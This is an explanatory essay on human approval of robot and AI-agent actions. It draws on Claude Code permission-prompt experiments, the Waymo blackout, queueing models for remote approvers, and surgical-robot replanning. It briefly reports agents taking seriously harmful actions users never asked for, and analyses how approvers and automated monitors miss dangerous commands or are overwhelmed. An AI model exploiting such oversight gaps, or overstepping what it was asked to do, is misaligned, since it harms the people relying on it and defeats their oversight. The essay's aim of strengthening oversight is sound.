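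### When the machine has already answered

People often accept a machine's answer even when they have reason not to, which psychologists call automation bias. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, participants judged faces before and after seeing a face recognition system's answer. When the system was wrong, their accuracy fell by 31% to 45% after they saw its answer, so many of them must have abandoned a correct answer. The drop was smallest when they had the most time, but that difference wasn't statistically significant, and the system made only two errors at each level of time pressure.

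An automated aid doesn't always change accuracy much. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, people were right 86.3% of the time with an aid and 88.3% without it. Time pressure had a larger effect, cutting accuracy from 90.4% to 83.7%, mostly because people missed more of the items they were looking for.

Asking for consent can still be worthwhile overall. *Teammates Instead of Tools* compared ways of dividing work between people and drones that identified targets. People performed better, with less stress and a lower workload, when the drones asked for consent or acted unless vetoed than when the drones only gave advice. Some participants disliked having to veto, and one would "rather confirm first before the drone does". These results are for the whole mission, though, and a team can do better on average while approving most of the drones' mistakes.

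### Can people judge a robot's plan?

*PerceptTwin* (Gauthier, Morin and Paull, 2026) comes closest to a direct test of whether people catch bad plans. Its software builds a simulation of a room from the map a robot makes with its cameras, then runs the robot's plan in that simulation. The researchers asked 93 people to predict whether plans would succeed. Everyone saw a picture of the scene and either a video of the raw map (a cloud of coloured points) or a video of the simulated robot carrying out the plan.

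The simulated video improved people's predictions by up to 18% for plans that the robot couldn't carry out. For plans that ran to the end but might produce the wrong result, the improvement wasn't statistically significant. That is unfortunate, because a wrong result may go unnoticed, whereas a robot that can't carry out a plan will often visibly get stuck.

Only two of the study's questions concerned wrong results, and both were about the same tower of blocks. The 18% is also a little inflated. The simulation could display an error message when a step failed, so people may simply have read the answer. The right prediction for every plan of that kind was "failure", so anyone generally more pessimistic would have scored better.

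One of the plans shows why it is hard to judge a plan from text. It had the robot pick up a mug, open the fridge and put the mug inside. Most people could do this in that order, but a one-armed robot can't open the fridge while holding the mug. Participants knew the robot had one arm. Gauthier and colleagues suspect that people read "pick up" as something a person does. This is much like the pilots' problem of checking against their own expectations.

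People notice some errors. In *A Human-in-the-loop Approach to Robot Action Replanning through LLM Common-Sense Reasoning* (2025), users asked a language model to change a robot's plan, for example to pour less water, and three times they were dissatisfied because the changes were illogical or incoherent. Another user was only partly satisfied with a cleaning plan that matched the request, because the request had left out part of what the cleaning needed. Reviewing a plan can therefore help people find mistakes in their own instructions, although satisfaction ratings don't capture errors that nobody noticed.

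Some kinds of error are probably much easier to see than others. *VerifyLLM* (2025) analysed plans that small language models wrote for 71 instructions, and found missing steps, steps in the wrong order and an average of 7 to 10 unnecessary steps. An unnecessary step is at least there to read. To notice a missing one, the reviewer has to work out what the plan should have contained. (Those models had at most 3 billion parameters, and current planners should do much better.)

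A good plan can still lead to a bad action. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of software assistants, 717 tasks had plans with the highest quality rating, but 235 of them (33%) still ended in the wrong result. In about half of those failures, the assistant chose the right kind of action but filled in the wrong details, as if a robot picked up the wrong medicine bottle. Participants were most confident when the assistant planned and acted without them. Involving them in the planning lowered their confidence in the plan, which may have been appropriate given how often the results were wrong.

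### Permission prompts in a coding tool

The largest recent test of approval concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. By default, it used to ask before running a command or changing a file, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that this led to "approval fatigue". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of how carefully users check, because most of the commands are probably harmless and a perfectly attentive person would approve those too.

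In one experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. An automated check that uses a model to classify each action blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

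Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the remaining numbers follow from that.

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding a person to the automated check would have raised the dangerous commands stopped from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. People caught only 5% of the commands that the check missed, compared with 13.6% overall, so those commands were apparently harder for people to catch too.

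Fatigue was part of the problem. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. But even early on they approved five out of six, so giving people fewer prompts wouldn't be enough.

The comparison calls for caution because Anthropic was about to make the automated check the default in its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the check blocked in this experiment, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Still, none of this easily explains a gap as large as 75 percentage points.

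Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. The two groups of users may have differed in other ways. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

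People seem to take whole plans more seriously than single commands. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections must be about taste, since a programmer may prefer a different approach, but at least people are reading the plans. This somewhat supports asking a robot's owner to approve one plan instead of each step.

### How much of this applies to robots?

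The general pattern probably applies. A robot's approver also sees many harmless requests and few dangerous ones, usually while trying to get something else done. It would be surprising if a busy care worker read the two-hundredth request about a tray as carefully as the first. (How many requests one person can handle is a separate question.)

The 13.6% figure can't be assumed to hold for people approving robot actions. Some physical dangers are easier to recognize than dangerous commands. People need no training, for example, to worry about a knife near a toddler. A nurse also has more reason to be careful than the testers did, because the nurse is responsible for a real patient. But the testers could read exactly what the computer would run, whereas "Put the mug in the fridge" doesn't specify how the robot will move, so the approver has to imagine it. Nobody has run the equivalent experiment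 with robots, so approvers could turn out to be better or worse than the testers.

The 89% doesn't apply to robots either. The automated check reads commands in a language that computers can interpret exactly, and it can look up facts such as whether a destination is public. A robot's gate has to use imperfect sensors to locate people and objects.

If the people reviewing robots' plans turned out to be no better than the testers at catching bad ones, a robot clearing out a fridge should still ask about the insulin, but the reviewers' approval wouldn't be a good enough reason to let a robot lift residents.

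### Previews

One remedy is to show people a simulation of the plan before they approve it. JPL's engineers simulate every drive, and PerceptTwin suggests that simulations could also help ordinary people catch bad plans, at least those that can't work.

A preview repeats any errors in the map it is built from, so a package with a misread label would look right in the simulation too. The kind of simulation that PerceptTwin's participants watched took about an hour to build for a scene of about 30 objects. A faster version took about five minutes but chose objects less accurately, and in one scene it put a pickup truck where there was a van. An hour's wait is fine on Mars, where the rocks don't move, but in a kitchen people may move things before the simulation is ready.

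Simulations may be more useful for removing bad plans before a person sees them. Gauthier and colleagues let language-model planners revise their plans up to five times, using error messages from the simulation and comments from a separate model that judged the result. GPT-5's success rate rose from 24% to 88%. The judging model also made mistakes, such as requiring a tower of blocks to be inside a box when nobody had asked for that. A person is therefore still needed, but can spend less time on plans that would never have worked.

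### Show what will happen

The person approving a plan often sees the agent's description of the plan instead of the plan's effects. In 1995, the crew of a Boeing 757 on its way to Cali, Colombia, had clearance to fly to a beacon called Rozo and entered "R" in the flight computer. As Olson recounts, the computer used "R" for a different beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned almost completely around, which no one could have predicted from the letter alone. The crew took nearly a minute to realize this, and the aircraft flew into a mountain.

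A gate could instead build the request from the simulated result. PerceptTwin already compares the scene before and after a plan and lists the differences for its judge, and a designer could give that list to a person. The first two rows below come from PerceptTwin's tests and the third from the earlier example.

| Request in words | Effects to show the person |
|---|---|
| "Put the pepper in the cooler" | The pepper ends up on top of the cooler |
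| "Prepare the vegetables" | The robot uses a knife about 0.75 metres from a person |
| "Clear the table" | Plates go in the dishwasher, unopened letters in the recycling |

People would probably catch more bad plans if they saw the action itself instead of the agent's description of it, but the evidence so far comes from tests on language models. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, models acting as approvers caught 98% of attacks when they saw the action and 30% when they saw the description.

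Showing everything would be a mistake. In one simulator study that Olson cites, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed still missed the error, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers. People are worst at noticing actions they don't expect, so the display should probably start with anything the instruction didn't mention, such as the letters in the example of the cleared table.

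The wording of the question matters too. "Is this a school bus with active signals?" combines two questions, so "No" could mean that it isn't a school bus or that its signals are off. Nobody has shown that this ambiguity caused the mistake in Austin, but a remote agent would be less likely to give a wrong answer by accident if they had to mark the stop arms on the picture or confirm that both were folded in.

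### Evidence the planner didn't have

In the Mars example that Anthropic describes, engineers changed Claude's plan because of photographs that Claude hadn't seen. With only the orbital images, they might well have made the same judgement about the sand as Claude did. A robot's approver could similarly check a ceiling camera that the planner doesn't use, or scan a package's barcode by hand. This costs money, takes time and requires someone to maintain the second source, but it helps catch errors that the approver couldn't find by studying the robot's own picture.

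The order in which people see things may also matter. The participants in the face-matching experiment judged the faces before they saw the machine's answer, and many still deferred to it afterwards. A gate could keep the person's first answer and compare it with the robot's plan. For example, before showing its plan to throw out a carton of milk, the robot could ask the owner what should go. The gate would then block any item on which the plan and the owner's list differ until somebody has looked at it again. This takes more effort than pressing "yes", so it would be better suited to items such as medicine, where a mistake matters more.

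### Planting known errors

An employer can test how well its reviewers catch bad plans by mixing known bad plans into their ordinary work, as Anthropic did with its dangerous command. With a robot, the approval gate must discard the planted plan even if the reviewer approves it. The test should also count how many good plans the reviewer refuses, because a reviewer who refuses everything will catch every planted plan.

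Small tests give only a rough estimate of how many errors a reviewer catches. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted errors, the measured rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. That may be precise enough for the fridge example, where asking about the birthday cake is worthwhile if the reviewer notices at least half of the mistakes, leaving aside wrong refusals, but it would not be precise enough for lifting residents.

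Reviewers who know about planted errors will probably pay more attention. This is a benefit, but it means the test overstates how well reviewers catch bad plans in places that don't plant errors. People can also only plant errors they have thought of. A care home that tests its staff with wrong medicines and wrong rooms won't learn whether they would notice that the robot is about to block a fire exit.

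### A second approver

For the most dangerous actions, the HDP-P specification requires confirmation from a second authorized person. If two reviewers catch a bad plan with probabilities $d_1$ and $d_2$, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them catches it is

$$1 - (1-d_1)(1-d_2)$$

Two reviewers who each catch 80% of bad plans would together catch 96%, but if each catches only 13.6%, the two would catch 25% and still miss most bad plans.

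Assuming that two reviewers make mistakes independently is optimistic, because people who look at the same misleading picture tend to make the same mistake, and each may check less carefully because the other is there. The coding experiment gives a small example, in which one person and one machine together stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have stopped about 953, and the person would have added about 16 catches to the machine's instead of six.

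A second approver is more useful if they have different information than if they look at the same screen as the first. In a hospital, the pharmacist could check the medicine while the nurse checks the patient. But each approver would also slow the robot down and sometimes reject a good plan, so adding a second makes most sense for decisions that are rare and can wait, such as a surgical plan or the next day's drive on Mars.

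## Can human approvers keep up with many robots?

A company that runs a thousand robots can't employ a thousand people to approve what they do, or two thousand if every plan needs a second approver, so each person has to serve many robots. The number depends on how long a robot can run without help and how long a person takes to help it.

### Fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once the fan-out ($FO$). They calculate it from two quantities. Neglect time ($NT$) is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction effort ($IE$) is roughly the time a person spends on the robot whenever it needs attention. Each robot takes up $IE/(IE+NT)$ of the person's time, so

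$$FO = \frac{IE + NT}{IE}$$

If a robot needs 30 seconds of attention after every nine and a half minutes of running on its own, it takes up a twentieth of a person's time, so the fan-out, or the number of such robots one person can handle, is 20.

The formula assumes that the robots are alike, that they need help at different times, and that the twentieth robot takes no longer to help than the first. In practice, the twentieth probably takes longer. The person has to choose a robot, understand its situation, decide what it should do and turn the decision into a command. Olsen and Goodrich suspect that the need to understand each new situation limits fan-out the most, however capable the robots are. For example, someone who has just approved a path around a parked lorry needs a moment to see why another car has stopped outside a school.

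*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* found that the largest team a person can manage is always at least as big as the fan-out, so fan-out isn't a strict maximum. This is probably because robots need help at irregular times, which sometimes leaves the person free to help an extra robot. But robots sometimes have to wait for help. Waiting does little harm when they are surveying a field, but a fleet that needs quick answers should stay well below its fan-out.

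### A thousand robots, seven people

Suppose 1,000 robots each ask for approval once every two hours, and each answer takes 30 seconds. The work would fully occupy

$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 30}{7{,}200} \approx 4.2 \text{ people}$$

which is a fan-out of 240. If each robot asks every four minutes, the fan-out falls to 8 and the same fleet needs 125 people.

Nobody should staff the quieter fleet with exactly 4.2 people, because requests bunch up by chance. If they arrive at random and the answers vary in length, the standard formula for call centres gives these waits:

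| People on duty | Time spent answering | Average wait for someone to start |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 22 seconds |
| 6 | 69% | 5 seconds |
| 7 | 60% | 2 seconds |

Seven approvers seem more than enough for robots that send about eight requests a minute. By chance alone, 20 or more requests would arrive in a single minute only about once every 40 hours.

But this relies on the robots sending requests independently. If a power cut disrupts all of them at once and each starts sending a request every four minutes, 250 requests will arrive each minute, and seven people can answer only 14 of them. Within ten minutes, about nine in ten robots would be waiting. The queue would then level off because a waiting robot doesn't send another request, but each robot would wait about 67 minutes for an answer, run for three and a half minutes and get stuck again.

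The average workload barely reflects spikes in requests that share a cause. Three hours of these spikes a year would raise it only from 4.17 people to 4.21. A larger fleet smooths out independent requests, but it makes these spikes larger.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog. Some cars waited for answers and added to the congestion. The company eventually suspended service and told the cars to pull over.

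The Voice of San Francisco reports 1,593 stoppages in the affected area. Waymo told the newspaper that just over 800 cars had entered the area, so the average car stopped about twice, though some accounts mistake 1,593 for the number of cars. Each stoppage lasted two minutes or more, as KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) explains, and there was roughly one for every four or five dark signals crossed. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, counts at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve by hand and at least three that got in the way of emergency services, in one case delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes. One of the city's emergency dispatchers also spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders.

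It isn't clear that Waymo simply had too few people. The company later said it has about 70 remote agents on duty at any time. At 30 seconds per answer, 70 people could answer 8,400 questions an hour, probably more than the number of dark signals the cars crossed all day. But Waymo hasn't published how many requests it received or how long the answers took. The agents also had other cities to serve, and Waymo sends each request only to someone certified to handle it.

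Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, speculates that a poor system for ranking and assigning requests could have caused spiralling delays, beyond those from a shortage of people. Smith also points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering the second car in a line achieves nothing until someone answers the first. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety quoted by Fortune (2025), called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

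### Should the cars ask less?

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its service was new, and that they no longer suited the size of its fleet.

By the earlier rule, a question is worth asking only if the harm it can be expected to prevent outweighs the delay and effort it causes. On a quiet day, a question takes a few seconds of an agent's time. In a blackout, it also blocks a junction and makes every other car in the queue wait longer, so some questions that are normally worth asking may not be.

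The objection is that oversight then shrinks when the cars use it most. A blackout probably also makes a wrong crossing more likely and more harmful, because the streets are dark, emergency vehicles are out and police officers direct traffic by hand. In November 2026 Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars, partly because they had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Nothing connects that fault to the blackout update, but that kind of mistake would matter more in a car that crosses dark junctions without human approval.

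We don't know how often an agent's answer changed what the car would have done. The change made little difference if agents corrected one crossing in 10,000, but if they corrected one in 50, 7,000 unchecked crossings would include about 140 mistakes. Without that number, the change seems reasonable for an ordinary dark signal, but not for a junction where somebody is directing traffic.

### How many people do companies employ?

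In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked Aurora (2026), May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox for figures on remote assistance, including the share of sessions in which human input changed the driving plan. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles get help, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

Waymo's letter describes a fleet of over 3,000 cars and about 70 agents on duty, or about 43 cars per agent. Half the agents are in the United States and half in the Philippines. If each answer took 30 seconds, the agents could keep up as long as the average car requested help no more than once every 21 minutes, but nobody outside the company knows how often the cars do so. With today's 4,488 cars, 70 agents would have 64 each, but Waymo doesn't seem to have published a newer staffing figure. It reports that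 requests per mile have fallen.

Waymo says its agents take "a matter of seconds" on average to answer a request, and that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent replies. For the reasons above, this average is little help in predicting response times during a blackout.

The Senate report pays more attention to latency, the time a signal takes to travel between vehicle and agent. Company averages run from about 100 to 300 milliseconds one way. Waymo averages 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad, which the report treats as a serious risk. The extra tenth of a second is trivial next to a queue that lasts minutes, though there may be other good reasons to worry about overseas agents, such as their knowledge of local road rules. Regulators would learn more from the longest waits for an agent during the busiest hour of the year.

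A company also has to employ many more people than it has on duty at any one time. May Mobility's agents work six hours and 55 minutes per shift, excluding breaks. Keeping one seat filled around the clock therefore takes nearly five employees, each working five shifts a week. At that rate, the fleet with seven seats would need about 34 employees, and the one with 125 about 600. Aurora uses 12-hour shifts, which require fewer people but presumably tire them more.

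Tired or hurried people may also give wrong answers, which the fan-out formula doesn't count. If approvers clear a queue by spending ten seconds on each request instead of 30, the calculated fan-out roughly triples, but more mistakes like the one in Austin may get through. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote operators at road works, found that people could handle several requests in parallel within limits, but its participants were alert and rested.

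### When nobody answers

Every approval request needs a timeout and a default action for the robot to take if no one answers in time. The table compares four defaults for a robotaxi at an unlit traffic light and for a household robot that has asked whether to throw away the insulin it is holding.

| Default | Robotaxi at a dark signal | Robot holding insulin |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Blocks the junction | Insulin slowly warms up in the gripper |
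| Retreat to a safe state | Pulls over, if there is room | Puts the insulin back and closes the fridge |
| Proceed within narrower limits | Crosses slowly, as at a four-way stop, unless someone is directing traffic | Keeps the insulin but throws out the leftovers |
| Treat silence as consent | Crosses as planned | Throws the insulin away |

Waiting is a sensible default only where the robot isn't in anyone's way. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects incidents in which cautious stops caused problems. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped together in the travel lanes of a San Francisco neighbourhood with narrow streets and could not clear the road. In Austin, several cars pulled over in severe weather and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp.

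Most companies describe some kind of fallback for when no human responds. If nobody answers an Aurora truck, it makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Motional's cars stay in a "minimum risk condition", the industry's term for something close to a safe state, and the company may send staff to help. Smith seems right to want a stricter definition, under which a car has not reached that condition if it pauses in an active lane where a human driver wouldn't. Robots can also make the fallback easier by asking for help early. A car that asks 200 metres before a junction still has somewhere to pull over, but it may not if it waits until the stop line.

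Letting robots proceed within narrower limits keeps them working, but someone has to choose the limits beforehand and the robot has to detect when they apply. This suits tasks that can be done slowly or in part. It doesn't suit throwing away insulin, because discarding even half of it is risky.

The veto window described earlier treats silence as consent, which works much worse during a surge. In the example with 250 requests a minute and seven people, the approvers would see about 14 plans a minute and the other 94% would go ahead unseen. No queue of stuck robots would form, so the company might not notice that its oversight had failed. This default is tolerable for trivial actions, but those hardly need a request.

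The timeout should depend on how long the robot can safely stay where it is, not on how long people usually take to answer. After the timeout, the gate should refuse a late "yes", because the person was looking at an old scene. May Mobility reports that its system blocks expired commands. The robot should also withdraw any question it has resolved itself, so that people don't spend time on it when they are busiest.

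### Making each answer go further

Batching means grouping similar requests so that one answer covers them all. If 1,000 cars face 100 junctions with dark signals, and an answer about a junction holds for ten minutes, people need to give only ten answers a minute instead of 250. At 30 seconds each, that takes five people. However, one wrong answer misdirects every car that uses it. Batching therefore suits facts that the cars share, such as whether a signal is dark. Whether a pedestrian is in front of a particular car has to be judged separately for that car.

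A priority queue puts the most urgent request first. After the blackout, Waymo told San Francisco's supervisors that it had created a triage system, although it wouldn't disclose its ratio of operators to cars. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) has a fleet manager rank requests and forward driving questions to remote operators. *FleetAgent* (2026) uses software to identify the vehicles likely to need an operator.

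Ranking can go wrong if the score measures the wrong thing. Olsen and Goodrich describe a security system that shows a guard whichever camera detects the most movement, which in a wind storm means showing the guard trees. A score based on lack of progress has a similar flaw, since it keeps sending people back to a robot with a broken wheel that they would do better to abandon. For robotaxis, the score should probably account for what a car is blocking, so that a car in front of an ambulance comes before an empty one in a side street. Even a perfect ranking wouldn't let seven people answer 250 requests a minute, because it only decides who waits.

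Approving a class of actions in advance removes the need to request approval for each one. May Mobility's agents approve only choices that may take the car outside its "pre-approved driving behavior". A permission for blackouts could let any car in the affected area treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and cross at low speed until the power returns. The car would still have to ask if it detected a police officer or an emergency vehicle. This answers the objection about shrinking oversight better than just dropping the questions, because people still make the decision, and they make it before a blackout, when they have time to run simulations and consult the fire department. However, it depends on the car recognizing the exceptions, and the November recall suggests that police officers are hard to recognize.

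If requests still exceed what people can answer, the remaining option is to run fewer robots. Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are and will bring in more people, move work to another centre or reduce the number of available robotaxis. The fan-out formula can be reversed to find how many robots a given staff can serve. If each robot sends a request every four minutes, seven people can serve at most 56 robots, so the other 944 need to park before a queue forms. Waymo waited before suspending its service because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations. It could have stopped accepting new trips as soon as waiting times began to climb and let passengers already on board finish theirs.

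## What happens when the plan changes after approval?

Even when a person answers quickly, they approve a plan based on what they can see at that moment, and the robot acts later. In the hospital example, a nurse approves the delivery of medicine package P1 at 13:50, and robot 7 unlocks its drawer at Station 101 at 14:10. A lot can happen on the ward in those twenty minutes, and some of it, though not all, would have changed the nurse's mind.

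### Three kinds of change

The plan itself can change. For example, the robot finds a door locked and goes through the waiting room instead, or the pharmacy runs out of P1 and the planner picks P2. A gate can usually detect such a change by comparing the new plan with the permission.

The facts can also change while the plan stays the same. For example, the robot may still be taking P1 to Station 101 after the patient has moved to another ward. As with remembered approvals, a matching plan isn't enough, so the gate has to check the facts again.

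Finally, an action's effect can change while its description stays the same. Suppose the plan ends with "unlock drawer 1", and a technician swaps the drawers during a repair. The same command now opens the drawer that holds another patient's medicine, although the plan and the patient's details haven't changed. To catch this, the gate has to check what the command will do just before the robot carries it out, for example by scanning the drawer's contents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of software agents, describes a system called ZTAC that identifies the object an operation will reach before deciding whether to allow the operation, then checks at the moment of use that it does reach that object.

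### Between the check and the action

Security engineers call this problem "time of check to time of use". For example, a program checks that a user may open a file, someone replaces the file, and the program opens the replacement. For a robot, the gap between check and use begins when the approver looks at the scene and ends when the action is complete.

The acceptable gap between checking a fact and acting on it depends on how fast the fact can change. The floor in front of a robot can change within a second, so the robot's own controller has to keep checking it. A prescription or a patient's room may change over hours, so the gate could check them at the pharmacy and again before it unlocks the drawer. The package changes only if somebody handles it.

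A robot can sometimes finish an action before conditions change. The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) stitches soft tissue, which moves as the patient breathes. In *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis*, Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2022) had it push the needle through during the pause at the end of a breath. The tissue stays still for 1.143 seconds and the needle takes 0.5 seconds to pass through, which leaves about 0.6 seconds. A surgeon could hardly inspect the tissue and press a button in that time, so the surgeon has to give approval earlier and the robot has to time the stitch.

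Another option is to keep the situation from changing. Someone could still take P1 just after a final scan, but locking it in a drawer makes that much harder.

### Exact plan, range or goal

Whether a change matters also depends on what the person approved. An approval can cover one exact plan, with a particular path, package and station. It can cover a range of variations, such as any path along the public corridor at up to 1 metre per second, arriving before 14:30. Or it can cover a goal, such as "get this patient their medicine". The table shows how each kind of approval would work if three things went wrong with the delivery.

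| What happens | Exact plan | Range | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A linen trolley blocks half the corridor | Robot asks before steering round it | Robot steers round it | Robot steers round it, or cuts through a private office |
| The pharmacy has no P1 and offers P2 | Robot asks | Robot asks, unless the nurse listed P2 as a substitute | Robot takes P2 if the planner thinks it will do |
| A notice at Station 101 says to deliver to Station 103 | Robot asks | Robot asks | Robot goes to Station 103 |

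Tying approval to the exact plan means the robot has to ask about every trolley, which is impractical in a busy corridor. Tying it to the goal avoids this but creates worse problems with the package and the notice. P2 might be the same drug from another manufacturer or the same drug at twice the strength, and a pharmacist should make that judgement, not the planner.

The notice may be genuine, but anyone could have made it. Zhou and Zhang distinguish between information that may influence an agent's decisions and the authority to approve something. In their example, an agent can use a trusted directory to find the right recipient, but the directory doesn't give it permission to send the material to anyone else. A notice on a wall deserves less trust than a directory, so the robot should send the nurse a picture of it and ask what to do.

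A range works best here, but it covers only the variations somebody thought of, and it allows all of them, including bad ones. If P1 has to stay cold, a slow trip along the permitted corridor could spoil it well before 14:30.

It makes sense for an approval to combine exact terms, ranges and a goal. For a delivery to a patient, it should fix the package and the recipient exactly and allow a range for the path, speed and arrival time. The goal is useful as a reason to stop if the delivery no longer has a purpose, for example because the patient has gone home, even if it still matches every other field in the approval. But the goal shouldn't justify anything the other fields don't allow.

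### A test for material change

A change is material if the approver might reasonably have given a different answer had they known about it. A gate can't apply this test directly because it has no access to the nurse's judgment. The record therefore needs to include the facts the approver relied on, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest for reused approvals, along with a limit on how much each fact may change.

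Let $x_i^0$ be the value of item $i$ when the person approved, $x_i$ its value now, and $\tau_i$ the change that the approval tolerates. The change is material if

$$|x_i - x_i^0| > \tau_i \quad \text{for any } i$$

For the package, the patient and the station, any difference at all counts. For the robot's position, the tolerance might be a metre to either side of the planned path. A gate could then apply the test by asking four questions:

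1. Does the action now fall outside any field of the permission?
2. Has any fact the approver relied on changed by more than its tolerance since the approval?
3. Would the action affect a person or object that wasn't in the request?
4. Is the gate unable to answer any of these?

If the answer to any of the four questions is yes, the robot needs a new approval. The trolley doesn't require one, because all four answers are no. The answer is yes to the first question for P2, the second for the patient's move, the third for the swapped drawers, and the fourth for a broken barcode scanner.

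The second question measures change since the approval rather than since the last check, and the surgical robots discussed below show why. The third is the hardest to automate because the robot has to recognize everyone and everything it might affect. The fourth will produce some pointless questions, but without it a robot with a broken scanner would have more freedom than one with a working scanner.

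### Stitching tissue that moves

STAR's tolerance, for example, has a physical basis. Saeidi and colleagues used STAR to join two cut ends of small intestine (an anastomosis) by keyhole surgery. If the stitches are badly spaced, the join can leak.

The operator asks the robot for a plan. The robot waits until the tissue is still, builds a three-dimensional picture of it and proposes two stitching plans, one with evenly spaced stitches and one with extra stitches at the corners. It discards plans that are too noisy to use and warns of likely collisions between the tool and the tissue. The operator chooses a plan, and the robot records the positions of glowing markers that a surgeon has attached to the tissue.

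After each stitch, the robot takes another picture at the end of a breath. If any marker has moved more than 3 millimetres since the first picture, the robot suggests making a new plan, which the operator must approve. Otherwise it reports that the old plan is still usable, and the operator can continue. The researchers chose 3 millimetres because a larger shift is more than half the width of the tool's jaw, so stitches placed using the old plan would be in the wrong position.

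The researchers tested the robot on synthetic bowel and live pigs. The synthetic bowel moved as it would in a breathing patient, and the researchers also pulled it out of shape three times in each trial.

| | Synthetic bowel | Live pigs |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 5 | 4 |
| Stitches | 118 | 86 |
| Stitches placed correctly at the first attempt | 83% | 66% |
| Manual corrections | 20 | 29 |
| Average size of a correction | 3.1 mm | 3.9 mm |
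| Average time | 55 minutes | 62 minutes |

On synthetic bowel, surgeons who steered a da Vinci robot by hand repositioned the needle 0.44 times per stitch, compared with 0.17 for STAR, but they finished faster, in 32 minutes. Replanning and supervision accounted for about 20 minutes of STAR's extra time.

The pig results are harder to interpret. The only comparison was one pig that a surgeon stitched by hand in 26 minutes, repositioning the needle 9 times in 21 stitches. A week later, the researchers tested how much pressure each join could withstand, up to 1.2 pounds per square inch. The surgeon's join and two of STAR's reached the limit, while STAR's other two gave way at 0.12 and 0.23. With so few animals, the difference could be due to chance.

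For the live pig trials, the researchers also required a person to approve each firing of the needle, but the robot offered fewer plans and replanned less often. These trials therefore tested the approval of single actions more strictly, but tested the 3 millimetre rule less thoroughly. Saeidi and colleagues don't report how often the rule gave a false alarm or missed a shift that mattered.

The rule measures only how far the tissue has moved, so it can't catch errors with other causes. Many of the missed stitches had causes like an awkward corner, a badly positioned tool or a bite that was too shallow, and a person watching the screen had to notice these. The researchers plan to add a sensor that detects whether both layers of tissue are in the jaw before the needle fires, which would check the effect of the action directly.

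People have had to correct STAR less often over time. In the first version, which operated on bowel held outside the body, 57.8% of stitches needed no adjustment. Strickland's *Autonomous Robot Surgeon Bests Humans in World First* gives a roughly similar figure, reporting that researchers stepped in during about 40% of trials. Kam, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous System for Vaginal Cuff Closure via Model-Based Planning and Markerless Tracking*, later used STAR to close the incision left by removing a uterus. In four operations on synthetic tissue, 97.7% of stitches needed no manual adjustment. The one exception was at a folded edge that the needle couldn't have stitched correctly without help. However, the tissue sat in a fixed ring without breathing motion. A person also still approved every approach, needle firing and pull of the thread, and the 97.7% figure doesn't count those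 approvals as adjustments.

### Robots that learn from recordings

STAR's test for material change depends on having a list of stitches. Many newer surgical robots learn by imitation instead. *SurgVIL* (2026) uses open-source videos of operations to train them, while *SutureBot* (2025) is a benchmark for robots that carry out a whole suturing task. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) evaluates a robot that only manages the thread while a surgeon sews, and concludes that this kind of help is feasible.

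A robot that learns by imitation can choose each movement from the latest camera image. This should help when tissue moves, because the robot can adjust without stopping to replan. But it may never produce a list of stitches for a surgeon to approve, in which case there is no approved position from which to measure 3 millimetres.

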